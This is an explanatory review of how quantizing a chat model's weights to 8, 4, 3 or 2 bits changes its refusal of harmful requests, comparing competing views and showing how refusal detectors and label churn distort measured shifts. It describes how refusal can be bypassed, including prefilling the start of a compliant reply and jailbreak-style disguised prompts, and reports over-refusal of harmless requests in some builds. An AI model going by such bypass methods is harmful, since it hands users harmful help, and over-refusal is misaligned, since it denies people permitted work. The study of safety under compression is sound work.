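# Refusal of harmful requests in quantized language models, and the bit width at which it fails

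## How weights are rounded to fewer bits, and what refusal means here

Quantization compresses a language model by storing each of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, in fewer bits. Developers usually publish a model at full precision, which means 16 bits per weight. A quantized copy keeps about 8, 4, 3 or 2, so it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware, but rounding makes most of its weights slightly wrong. Developers also train chat models to decline requests for harmful help, and that training changes the same weights that quantization later rounds, so a quantized copy may fail to refuse requests that the original refused. It is an open question at what bit width, if any, this starts to happen.

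Storing weights in fewer bits makes a model much smaller and faster at generating text. The documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers, lists sizes and speeds for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. At 16 bits, the file takes 14.96 GiB and the model generates about 29 tokens (word pieces) per second. A popular 4-bit version takes 4.58 GiB and generates about 72 tokens per second. The 4-bit version is faster because a computer generating text spends most of its time fetching weights, as Lin, Tang and colleagues showed in *AWQ* (2023), and weights with fewer bits take less time to fetch. Prompt processing doesn't get this speedup, and in llama.cpp's figures it is slightly slower at 4 bits.

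Safety testing mostly comes before quantization. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), an opinion article, says that developers usually evaluate the model at full precision, someone then compresses it, and hardly anyone repeats the evaluation. A third party often does the compression. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files (llama.cpp's format) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The 198 usable repositories came from 61 publishers, and none recorded the software environment that produced the file. An outsider who wants to confirm that such a file is only a rounded copy of the original model therefore has to guess part of the procedure.

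It is less clear how many people run quantized copies. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, writes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, but gives no count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, puts quantized derivatives at about 4% of downloads. That figure leaves out everyone who downloads the original and quantizes it themselves, which takes a single command. It seems safe to say that people often run quantized copies, but not that they mostly do.

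### Rounding six weights

A quantizing program handles weights in small groups, commonly 64 neighbours from one row of a weight matrix, and fits a separate ruler of evenly spaced values to each group. The documentation of MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, sets out the recipe for a bit width b:

- step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)
- code = (weight − smallest weight) / step, rounded to a whole number
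- restored weight = smallest weight + step × code

The file holds the codes. When the model runs, the program turns them back into approximate weights and computes with those.

As an example, six made-up weights run from −0.12 to 0.18, a range of 0.30. Four bits give 16 codes, 0 to 15, which divide the range into 15 steps of 0.02. Two bits give only 4 codes, which divide it into 3 steps of 0.10.

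| Weight | 4-bit code | Restored | Error | 2-bit code | Restored | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.120 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| −0.053 | 3 | −0.06 | −0.007 | 1 | −0.02 | +0.033 |
| −0.007 | 6 | 0.00 | +0.007 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.013 |
| 0.024 | 7 | 0.02 | −0.004 | 1 | −0.02 | −0.044 |
| 0.071 | 10 | 0.08 | +0.009 | 2 | 0.08 | +0.009 |
| 0.180 | 15 | 0.18 | 0 | 3 | 0.18 | 0 |

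At 4 bits no error exceeds half a step, 0.01, and the six weights stay distinct. At 2 bits three different weights land on −0.02, and one of them, 0.024, changes sign. The average size of the error rises from 0.0045 to 0.0165. (The fifth weight has the same error at both widths by luck, because 0.08 lies on both rulers.)

The last column for each width shows the rounding error, which is the restored weight minus the original. Once a tool has written the file, each weight's error is the same in every run, though the errors look like noise. A *build* is one such file, made from one model by one tool with one set of options. Each build has its own pattern of errors.

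For a fixed range, the step size depends only on the number of steps, which is 255 at 8 bits, 15 at 4, 7 at 3 and 3 at 2. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step 17 times larger. Going from 4 to 3 multiplies it by 2.1, and going from 3 to 2 multiplies it by 2.3. For the six weights above, the steps are about 0.001 at 8 bits, 0.02 at 4, 0.043 at 3 and 0.1 at 2.

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for rounding error. If errors spread evenly across a step, their variance is the step squared divided by 12, so removing a bit roughly quadruples it. The increase is larger at low widths, where going from 3 bits to 2 multiplies the variance by (7/3)², or about 5.4. The error still grows by fairly steady multiples, with no sudden jump at any particular width. If refusal does collapse suddenly at some width, the explanation has to involve how the model responds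 to the error.

Weights are rounded in small groups because of outliers. Suppose the largest of the six weights were 1.38 instead of 0.18. The range would be 1.50 and the 4-bit step 0.10, so the other five weights would be rounded as coarsely as they were at 2 bits. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for whole matrices, where a single large value leaves many of the available codes almost unused. Dividing the matrix into small blocks limits the loss of precision to the block that contains the outlier.

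### Bits per weight

Smaller groups take more storage, because the file must hold a step size (the *scale*) and a starting value (the *offset*) for every group. If each takes 16 bits, every group needs 32 extra bits, so a nominal 4-bit build with groups of 64 weights takes 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 raise that to 5. Kaya's builds, made with MLX's default recipe, average 4.5 bits per weight for the 4-bit version and 8.5 for the 8-bit version.

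The GGUF levels stray further from their names. These are llama.cpp's figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Level | Nominal bits | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F16 (original) | 16 | 16.00 | 14.96 |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 3.16 | 2.95 |

So the "2-bit" file averages more than 3 bits, less than half a bit below the smallest ordinary 3-bit level. Part of the excess is the stored scales and offsets, which bring the Q2_K layout to 2.625 bits. The rest comes from storing some of the file's weights in a finer format, which, as Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide explains, cuts the error a good deal for slightly more space. Kurt quotes lower averages, about 4.5 bits for Q4_K_M, which match the basic block layout better than a whole file. The mix's effect on the average also varies by model, and Q4_K_M took 5.00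 bits on Kaya's 3-billion-weight models.

Ferrara writes that precision labels understate a build's compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but the llama.cpp labels overstate it. A Q2_K file takes 3.16 bits per weight, while a plain 2-bit build with groups of 64 takes 2.5. A study in which the plain build stops refusing therefore doesn't necessarily contradict one in which the Q2_K build still refuses.

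Even files with the same exact level name can store their weights differently. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce one publisher's Q4_K_M file of granite-4.2-3b, an IBM model, using llama.cpp's default settings for that level. Only 263 of the file's 363 tensors (blocks of weights) matched, because the publisher had stored the attention weights in 5-bit and 6-bit formats. All 363 matched when they used the publisher's actual settings. The model's description page listed only the name Q4_K_M.

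### The methods in common use

The worked example uses *round-to-nearest*, the simplest method, which rounds each weight to the closest value allowed for its group and needs no data besides the weights. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) note in *GPTQ* that the method works well at 8 bits but loses accuracy under stronger compression.

GPTQ rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded so that the layer's output on some sample text stays as close as possible to the original. A weight can therefore be rounded to a value other than the one nearest its original value.

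AWQ, a method by Lin and colleagues, reduces the rounding error on a small share of weights that matter far more than the rest. These are the weights that multiply large activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while reading and writing). AWQ multiplies these weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. This scaling leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error on those weights by about that factor, because the rounding step for the group hardly changes. On OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels at 3 bits reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.54 to 11.92, compared with 10.86 for the unrounded model.

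Both methods use sample text to keep each layer's output close to the original. Neither method's objective includes a term for refusal, so they preserve refusal only to the extent that it depends on outputs the sample text happens to produce.

NF4, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced, spaces its 16 values unevenly. Trained weights tend to follow a bell curve centred on zero, so NF4 places the values close together near zero and further apart at the ends, aiming for each value to represent about the same number of weights. It needs no sample text. It quantizes weights in blocks of 64, with one 32-bit scale per block. These scales would add half a bit per weight, but quantizing the scales too cuts that to 0.127 bits.

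The older GGUF levels, such as Q8_0 and Q4_0, use blocks of 32 weights with one scale each. The levels with a K in the name use super-blocks of 256 weights, divided into smaller groups whose scales are also quantized. A final S, M or L stands for a small, medium or large variant. For the K levels, the tool searches for the scale that gives each block the least error. The user can supply an *importance matrix*, statistics from running the model on sample text, to make the search favour some weights over others. Two Q4_K_M files of the same model can also differ because of this matrix.

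*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes quantization of the weights, of the activations, and of the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens that the attention mechanism uses at each new token. The evidence on refusal here concerns quantized weights, with the rest left at or near full precision. On reasoning tests, Liu and colleagues found 4-bit weights nearly lossless and 3-bit weights risky, so a model's abilities start to suffer at roughly the same bit width as its refusals.

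### How a chat model comes to refuse

A model that has only been trained to predict large amounts of text does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers usually train it to refuse in two stages. First, they train it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Then people or another model compare replies to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. The preferred reply is a refusal if the request is harmful and a useful answer if it is harmless. Without enough comparisons for harmless requests, the model would learn to refuse far too many of them.

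As a result, an opening like "I cannot" becomes more likely than "Sure" after a harmful request. Downloaded weights come with no separate filter unless the developer or the user adds one. Kaya, drawing on earlier work, reports that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and depends largely on a single direction in the model's activations. If a user writes the first words of a compliant reply for the model, the model will often continue it. An error that changes only those first tokens could therefore change the whole reply.

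The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. *Harmful compliance* means supplying the harmful content. A reply can also be evasive, off topic or gibberish, so the rates of refusal and harmful compliance may not add up to 100%. At very low bit widths, a lower refusal rate may mean only that the model can no longer write a coherent sentence. Many studies report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts that they count as getting a harmful reply. All of these figures depend on how the study labels replies. *Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request. The *shift* is the change in a rate, in percentage points, from the original model to a quantized build on the same prompts. If the original refuses 92% and the build refuses 85%, the shift is −7.

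Measured refusal rates also depend on the prompts, and three sets recur. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), includes 500 harmful behaviours written as plain instructions. An attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. Most safety-trained models refuse these instructions when asked directly, so the set is good for detecting a loss of refusals after quantization. It is poor for detecting an increase because the original model's refusal rate has little room to rise.

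The harmful requests in WildJailbreak are disguised with tactics collected from real users' attempts to get around refusal. Unquantized models refuse much less often on this set. In Kaya's main test, Llama-3.2-3B at full precision fulfilled 45% of the 400 WildJailbreak prompts, so a quantized version could fulfill either more or fewer. The set also contains 210 harmless requests disguised in the same style.

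XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. If a quantized build refuses more of these prompts as well as more harmful ones, it has become more likely to refuse in general without getting better at telling harmful requests from safe ones. Its refusal rate on the safe prompts has to be compared with the original model's, because Kaya's three models already refused between 17% and 26% of them, in whole or in part, at full precision.

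## Three views of where refusal is lost

Researchers who have compared quantized chat models with their originals disagree about where refusals start to disappear. Some find that refusal survives at 8 and 4 bits and fails only below that (the *threshold view*). Others hold that every reduction in bits makes a model somewhat less safe (the *steady-loss view*). Still others hold that bit width doesn't determine whether refusal survives, because builds with the same number of bits can behave very differently (the *build view*).

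### The threshold view

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models from six families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Six models judged about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety. They worry more about temperature, which makes vulnerable models refuse inconsistently, and they found that the effects of quantization and temperature mostly don't compound.

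They advise that 8-bit and 4-bit builds can be reasonable if the model has strong safety training. The clear loss at 4 bits was in SmolLM3-3B, the model that did worst at full precision. One possible explanation is that a small error changes a model's answer only when the model is already close to complying.

Prasad and Pal tested nothing below 4 bits, so the claim that refusal fails there needs other support. Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) made an earlier version of the argument in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. They compressed models with 13 billion weights and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. At 8 bits, the compressed models kept the strengths and weaknesses of the originals. This was true even of the base Llama 2, which has had no safety training, so they infer that keeping these traits doesn't depend on alignment. The chat version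 of Llama 2 also held up well at 4 bits. They advise starting from a trustworthy model, because the compressed copy will resemble it.

One view is that the model loses its ability to follow instructions at 3 bits. Proponents of this view tested a 3-bit GPTQ build of the Llama 2 chat model. It ignored a standing instruction to avoid toxic content, and on another task it stopped answering in the requested format. If refusal depends on the same ability, it could fail abruptly without any jump in the rounding error.

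Much of this evidence isn't about refusing harmful requests, though. Hong and colleagues count any answer outside the expected set as a "refusal", such as a reply other than "agree" or "disagree", so a confused answer counts too. Their work is better evidence for a threshold in general than for one specific to harmful requests.

### The steady-cost view

Earlier studies found that even slight fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can weaken a full-precision model's refusals. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that quantization changes the weights more than slight fine-tuning does. Quantizers preserve usefulness but don't protect refusal, so refusal should weaken further with each bit removed. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was quantized with AWQ, the attack success rate rose at every step, from 10.5% at 8 bits to 38.6% at 2 bits.

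They also tried a repair. They estimated how much each weight matters to the model's replies by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which approximates the effect of removing the weight. In the AWQ version of the repair, they kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4. Attack success returned almost to its level before quantization. This seems to further support the view that refusal sits in particular weights, which ordinary quantizers round like any others.

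But their default setting treats the top 60% of weights as critical. If they used it here, the repaired model averages about 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting scales and offsets. It may refuse better only because most of its weights were never quantized.

Their comparison of methods has a similar problem, because three of the four quantization methods they tested (AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA) also train the model further, and they start from the premise that further training can weaken refusal. Some of the loss may therefore come from the training. AWQ involves no such training, so its results are better evidence of the effect of quantization alone.

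The reasoning also has a gap, because a quantizer that doesn't account for refusal will probably change it but could make a model refuse more rather than less. Refusal would fall consistently only if most changes to the weights weakened it. That's plausible, since slight fine-tuning can weaken refusal, but it needs separate evidence.

### The build view

Kaya tested whether any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would shift a given model's behaviour in the same direction, or whether the direction depends on exactly which weights the rounding moves, and which way. Kaya made artificial errors as large as the real ones by shuffling them, reversing their signs or replacing them with random noise. The shuffled and random errors had little effect on average, while the reversed errors tended to shift behaviour the other way. Kaya concludes that the specific rounding error determines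 the direction of the shift. Two studies of the same model at the same bit width could therefore disagree without either having made a mistake.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reaches a similar position after comparing six models in GGUF formats and in 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions. With a language model as judge, AWQ changed a model's refusal rate by as much as 57 percentage points, whereas no Q4_K_M build changed it by more than 3. Ordinary quality scores often did not reveal a loss of refusal, and some builds scored better than their originals while refusing much less. Kadadekar therefore wants developers to test refusal directly, alongside quality.

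Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared 66 quantized variants of four models in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. No method was consistently best across benchmarks, bit widths and models. Methods designed for a particular bit width did well at that width, such as AWQ at 4 bits and AQLM at 2. Reporting only the bit width therefore omits whether the method suits it.

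These researchers don't quite agree on what should replace bit width as a predictor. Kadadekar's results suggest that the quantization method matters, and that AWQ and GPTQ are the ones to distrust. In Kaya's tests, AWQ shifted one model but not another, so knowing both the method and the bit width wouldn't be enough to predict how a quantized model behaves.

### How all three could be partly right

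The threshold view is mostly a claim about typical builds, the steady-cost view about the average trend, and the build view about the spread around that average. Suppose, for illustration, that 4-bit builds lose 2 points of refusal on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A study of nine models would find about five losses and four gains, and might reasonably report no general effect. A study large enough to measure the average would find a small average loss. Someone who compared two builds could easily find a gap of 10 points.

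The studies' findings overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues found the steepest rise in attack success between 4 and 3 bits, as the threshold view predicts. Kadadekar's results for GGUF builds alone also fit that view fairly well. Hong and colleagues found that GPTQ builds made with different text samples could score quite differently even at 4 bits, so they recommended testing heavily compressed models in full.

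Bit width could determine how far refusal shifts, while the pattern of rounding errors in a particular build determines the direction. Kaya found that the shift grew roughly in proportion to the size of the error when the pattern stayed the same. If this holds across bit widths, most 8-bit builds would hardly shift, and the shift at 3 bits would be about twice as large as at 4. This is an extrapolation, because rounding to a different width also changes the pattern of errors.

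### The disputed points

That still leaves five points on which the views part.

1. How should a study count refusals? Hong and colleagues count off-format answers, Chen and colleagues report attack success, and Kaya asks a judge whether the reply did what the request asked for. On one of Kadadekar's builds, a text-pattern detector and the judge differed by 65 points, so some disagreements about quantization may really be about labelling.

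2. Are losses at 4 bits real, and are they general? A few changed labels may be noise, and a real loss may occur only in small or weakly trained models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found significant changes at 4 bits in four of eight models, which is too many to dismiss and too few to call a rule. All four are small, with under 2 billion weights.

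3. Does the drop below 4 bits come at one place? Many studies can't tell, because they test only the original and one quantized version. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, point out that such a design can't separate gradual decline from a threshold. There is a warning from a neighbouring technique, too. When Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the KV cache of eleven models instead of their weights, the point of collapse varied by four bits between model families.

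4. Do bits matter more, or the particular build? To answer this, a study has to compare several builds at the same width with the same prompts and the same judge. Their actual bits per weight should match as well.

5. What does a rise in refusal mean? Prasad and Pal treat lower attack success as compatible with safety being intact. Kaya found that a 4-bit model which complied with fewer jailbreaks also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. That model hadn't become better at recognising harm. Attack success alone would not have revealed this.

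### What each view has trouble explaining

It would count against the threshold view if ordinary 4-bit builds of well-trained models often lost many refusals while still writing coherent replies. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results come close to showing this. Prasad and Pal could answer that weak models are the exception, but a model can't lose more than 50 points of refusal unless it refused more than half of the requests before quantization. A better reply would be that those particular builds were faulty, though Prasad and Pal would then be conceding a good deal to the build view.

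A repeatable rise in refusal after rounding is hard to reconcile with the steady-cost view. Its defenders could say that a model which refuses more harmless requests has also got worse, and often they would be right. But if both more refusal and less refusal count as a loss of safety, almost any change would confirm the view. The view is testable only if it predicts that harmful compliance usually rises, and harmful compliance did not rise in most of Prasad and Pal's models.

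The build view does not easily explain patterns that follow bit width. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests, and Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory permits. Kadadekar's GGUF builds changed little down to Q4_K_M and more at Q3_K_S and Q2_K. If different methods all caused large losses at the same low width, the details of a build would matter much less at that width.

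*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* reports an 8-bit result that none of the three views fully explains: the refusal rate of SmolLM2-1.7B rose by about 12 points. On the threshold view, there should have been almost no change, and on the steady-cost view, any change should have been a decrease. The build view allows an increase but doesn't explain why such a small rounding error would produce one that large.

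## How the way refusal is counted changes the answer

Most studies of quantized models count refusals with an automatic detector, either a list of phrases or a second model, and every detector makes mistakes. If the detector makes different mistakes on the quantized model's replies than on the original's, the measured refusal rate will shift even when the model refuses as often as before. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge work out how large this effect can be.

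Let r be the true refusal rate of the original model. The detector's *sensitivity* s is the share of real refusals that it counts as refusals, and its *specificity* c is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out. Then:

- measured rate = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

The left half is the refusals it catches and the right half is its false alarms. Write r′, s′ and c′ for the same quantities in the quantized build. Subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

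- measured shift = (s + c − 1)(r′ − r) + (s′ − s) r′ − (c′ − c)(1 − r′)

Each piece has its own meaning.

- (s + c − 1)(r′ − r) is the true shift, shrunk by the detector's ordinary errors. With s = 0.8 and c = 0.9, a true fall from 80% to 60% shows up as 14 points instead of 20. If the detector is better than chance, this piece always has the right sign.
- (s′ − s) r′ appears when the detector catches a larger or smaller share of the real refusals in the build than in the original.
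- −(c′ − c)(1 − r′) appears when the rate of false alarms changes, for example because the detector counts garbled text as a refusal and the build produces more of it.

Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after quantization, and the refusal detector never raises a false alarm. The original model nearly always refuses in stock phrases, so the detector's sensitivity, the share of refusals it catches, is 0.95. The quantized model uses less familiar wording, and sensitivity falls to 0.60. Measured refusal drops from 76% (0.95 × 0.80) to 48% (0.60 × 0.80), and the whole 28-point drop comes from the change in sensitivity.

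Errors in counting refusals can also hide a real loss of refusal. If true refusal fell from 80% to 30% while specificity fell from 1 to 0.5 and sensitivity stayed perfect, the measured rate would fall only from 80% to 65%.

Epidemiologists' standard correction for imperfect tests, applied here, divides the measured shift by s + c − 1. This removes the shrinkage if the detector is equally accurate on both models. It doesn't help with the other two pieces, because they depend on how the detector's accuracy changes between the models. Measuring that change requires checking replies from both the build and the original.

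*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) reports a case much like the worked example, but with a compressed KV cache instead of rounded weights. Qwen2.5-3B responded to 200 harmful prompts, each with a long stretch of filler text, once with its full cache and once with part of the cache discarded. Keyword matching put the refusal rate at 98.0% with the full cache and 80.5% with the reduced one. A trained classifier put it at 99% or more both times, and people who read the disputed replies mostly agreed with the classifier. The gap was smaller with short filler texts, so a fixed correction wouldn't work.

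*Technical Report 134 v3* (Banterhearts, 2026), the longer write-up of Kadadekar's experiments, gives an example from weight quantization. It compares Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with a 4-bit GPTQ build of it. A detector with about 15 patterns put the refusal rate at 58.6% for the original and 3.2% for the 4-bit build, a drop of 55 percentage points. A language-model judge put the rates at 70.0% and 41.9%, a drop of 28 points. If the judge is right and the patterns raised no false alarms, the share of refusals the detector caught fell from about 84% to 8%.

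Kadadekar also found that builds whose refusals opened in more varied ways tended to have lost more refusals (a correlation of −0.78). Some of that correlation may come from the detector, which matches a fixed list of phrases and so will catch fewer refusals as the wording gets more varied.

### How accurate the detectors are

Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 520 AdvBench prompts, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Two annotators, who saw neither the model nor the bit width, labelled 90 of the replies, plus 10 replies to harmless requests. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.38, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The final labels were set after those disagreements were settled. The detectors performed as follows against the final labels for the AdvBench replies (WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter safety classifier,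 judged 86 of the 90).

| Detector | Share of real refusals caught | Share of its "refusals" that were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline keyword detector | 33% | 68% |
| Corrected keyword detector | 80% | 80% |
| WildGuard | 95% | 83% |

The baseline detector looks for 30 phrases in the first 200 characters of a reply. One family of models writes "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the list doesn't include. Other replies ramble for more than 200 characters before refusing. The corrected detector uses the same phrases but converts curly apostrophes to straight ones and searches the whole reply.

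The 33% understates how well the baseline detector works in ordinary use, because the sample over-represents hard cases. Abbas and colleagues deliberately included 20 replies with these two faults, and they favoured replies on which their automatic methods disagreed. Without those 20 replies, the baseline detector caught 60% of refusals. Over all the AdvBench replies, it counted 91% as many refusals as the corrected detector.

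Of the two faults, long preambles are the more worrying for quantization. Rounding could easily make them longer or more common, and the detector would then count a change in style as a loss of refusal. If a model uses curly apostrophes at every bit width, the detector misses its refusals at every bit width, which only shrinks the measured shift.

Harmful compliance is harder to detect than refusal. WildGuard flagged 82% of the replies that the annotators considered at least partly harmful, and 79% of its flags were correct. The smaller Llama Guard 3, with 1 billion weights, flagged 56% of those replies, and half of its flags were correct.

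Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that the type of judge biases the attack success rate in a predictable direction. Trained classifiers flagged too many replies as harmful, while general language models used as judges missed too many. Gao proposes multiplying a classifier's attack success rate by the share of its flags that are correct, which lowered the rate by about 16% in that data. This is reasonable for a single model, but using the same multiplier for a quantized model and its original could mislead. The share of correct flags depends on how common harmful replies are, so it changes when quantization changes how often the model gives them, even if the classifier is as good as before.

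Some judges also react to an opening refusal and pay too little attention to the rest of the response, so a build that apologises and then complies would look safer than it is. Gao reports that an opening refusal fooled a careful human annotator twice.

Kadadekar had a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies, and it agreed with the main judge, Gemma 3 12B, on 89.9% of them. None of the builds that Kadadekar had classed as dangerous changed category. Claude was stricter about harmful content with a disclaimer, so the choice of judge doesn't seem to have exaggerated the losses. But no person labelled any of these replies, and two language models can make the same mistakes.

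### The 4-bit loss after calibration

Abbas and colleagues had human labels for only 90 of the 12,480 replies, so they estimated rates for the full set. They sorted the replies into four groups, according to whether the corrected keyword detector counted a refusal and whether Llama Guard flagged the reply. They used the labelled replies in each group to estimate the share that were really refusals and the share that were really harmful. They then weighted these shares by the size of each group at each bit width to get rates calibrated to human judgement.

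In this method, quantization changes the estimate only by moving replies between groups. If annotators label 90% of the replies in one group and 20% of those in another as refusals, moving 100 replies from the first group to the second lowers the estimated number of refusals by 70.

| Measure, all eight models pooled | 16 bits | 4 bits | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, corrected keyword detector | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
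| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusal, calibrated to human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, calibrated to human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

Refusal falls by 4.7 points under the keyword count. Of those, about 2.6 points became harmful compliance, about 1.0 became replies that neither refuse nor help, and the remaining 1.1 were still refusals that the detector missed. Treating the full 4.7-point drop as a rise in harmful replies would overstate that rise by about 80%.

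The 95% interval for the rise in harmful compliance is 1.7 to 3.5 points, which is narrow for a study with 90 relevant human labels. The harmful compliance rate is far less certain and could be anywhere from 19% to 37% for the original models. The interval for the rise is narrow because the method assumes that, within each group, the share of harmful replies is the same at every bit width, so most of the uncertainty about that share cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

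The calibration assumes that the combined errors of two detectors don't change with quantization, which is close to assuming away the original concern that a detector's errors might. If harmful replies were 2.6 points rarer within every group at 4 bits than at 16, the estimated rise would disappear, and if they were 2.6 points more common, it would double. The difference estimated from the annotated replies is 4.9 points, with an interval from −23 to +31, which is too wide to show whether the assumption holds.

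The direction of the effect is better supported, because WildGuard and the corrected keyword detector agreed on whether refusal rose or fell at 4 bits for each of the eight models.

The pooled figure is also a poor guide to any particular model, because the models vary so much. Nearly half of the drop in refusals counted by keyword comes from one model, SmolLM2-1.7B. At full precision, three of the eight models refused fewer than 15% of the prompts, so their rates could not fall far, and two others refused more than 98%, so theirs had almost no room to rise.

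### Labels that change without a shift in the rate

Even a perfect detector would report many changed labels after quantization. Kaya compared 8-bit builds of three small models with their originals on 562 harmful requests. To make refusal harder, Kaya began the model's reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant one. The 8-bit builds predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, but most of their replies differed somewhere in the wording.

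| Model | Labels that changed at 8 bits | Shift in harmful replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 |

None of the shifts differs significantly from zero. Kaya calls the share of changed labels *churn*. For Qwen2.5-3B, about 54 prompts changed label, roughly 29 towards harm and 25 away from it. Labels probably change in both directions because many replies are close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a tiny change in an early token can lead to either outcome.

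Churn at 4 bits was about twice as high, at 8% to 19%, but random sampling alone can produce similar churn. Two sampled runs of the *same* full-precision model gave different labels for 15% of prompts with Qwen2.5-3B and 19% with Llama-3.2-3B. A list of requests that the original refused and the 4-bit build answered therefore proves very little, because two runs of the original could yield a similar list. Changes that go mostly one way are better evidence. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired labels, uses only the prompts whose label changed and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would.

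Labels can change between runs even without random sampling. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful prompts. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so five repeated runs should be identical, but the labels changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. Larsen suspects that small numerical differences on the graphics card cause this. The study didn't compare quantized builds.

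Part of this churn came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. Among prompts whose five replies matched character for character, this happened for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 with Llama 3.1 8B. The judge ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one run at temperature zero agrees with the majority of five runs on 98.7% of prompts. At temperature 1.0, the agreement is 90.3%, and using three runs raises it to 94.8%. Repeated runs matter most for claims about particular prompts. When measuring a shift in the overall refusal rate, much of the variation between runs cancels out, and adding prompts also helps.

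### Batch order and reply length

Programs often process prompts in batches. With LLM.int8(), the standard 8-bit option in a widely used Hugging Face library, the reply to a prompt depends on which others are in its batch. This method rounds activations as well as weights. Abbas and colleagues ran SmolLM2-1.7B on the 520 AdvBench prompts in two orders. At 16 bits, 92% of the replies were identical in both orders and one keyword label changed. At 8 bits, only 4% were identical and 35 labels changed.

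Fifteen refusals appeared only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled one, so the changes nearly cancelled. The model's puzzling rise in refusal at 8 bits therefore appears in both orders, at 9.2 points in one and 10.0 in the other. On a multiple-choice test, however, reshuffling the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantizing the model did. Keeping the activations at 16 bits removed this dependence on batching, and the 4-bit NF4 builds, which round only the weights, hardly showed it. The batching effect is mainly a reason to distrust small shifts measured with LLM.int8(), and it shouldn't affect most of the 4-bit evidence.

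The limit on reply length can matter more. To save time, studies stop the model after a set number of tokens, which may cut a reply off just as the harmful part begins. Kaya set the limit at 128 tokens, and 85% of the replies from the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B reached it. Many of these opened with something like a refusal, started to comply and then broke off. Kaya's judge counted a reply as compliance only if it contained the harmful content itself, whereas Kaya, labelling by hand, also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The two sets of labels differed on 27.9% of the replies that hit the limit and on 12.9% of those that ended by themselves.

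Because of that difference in reading, the shift towards harm for the same build and prompts was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 by the human ones, though the human estimate has a very wide interval (6 to 33 points). Tripling the limit on 150 of the prompts left a shift of similar size, so the short limit probably didn't create the effect, but it did make the measured size depend heavily on who was labelling.

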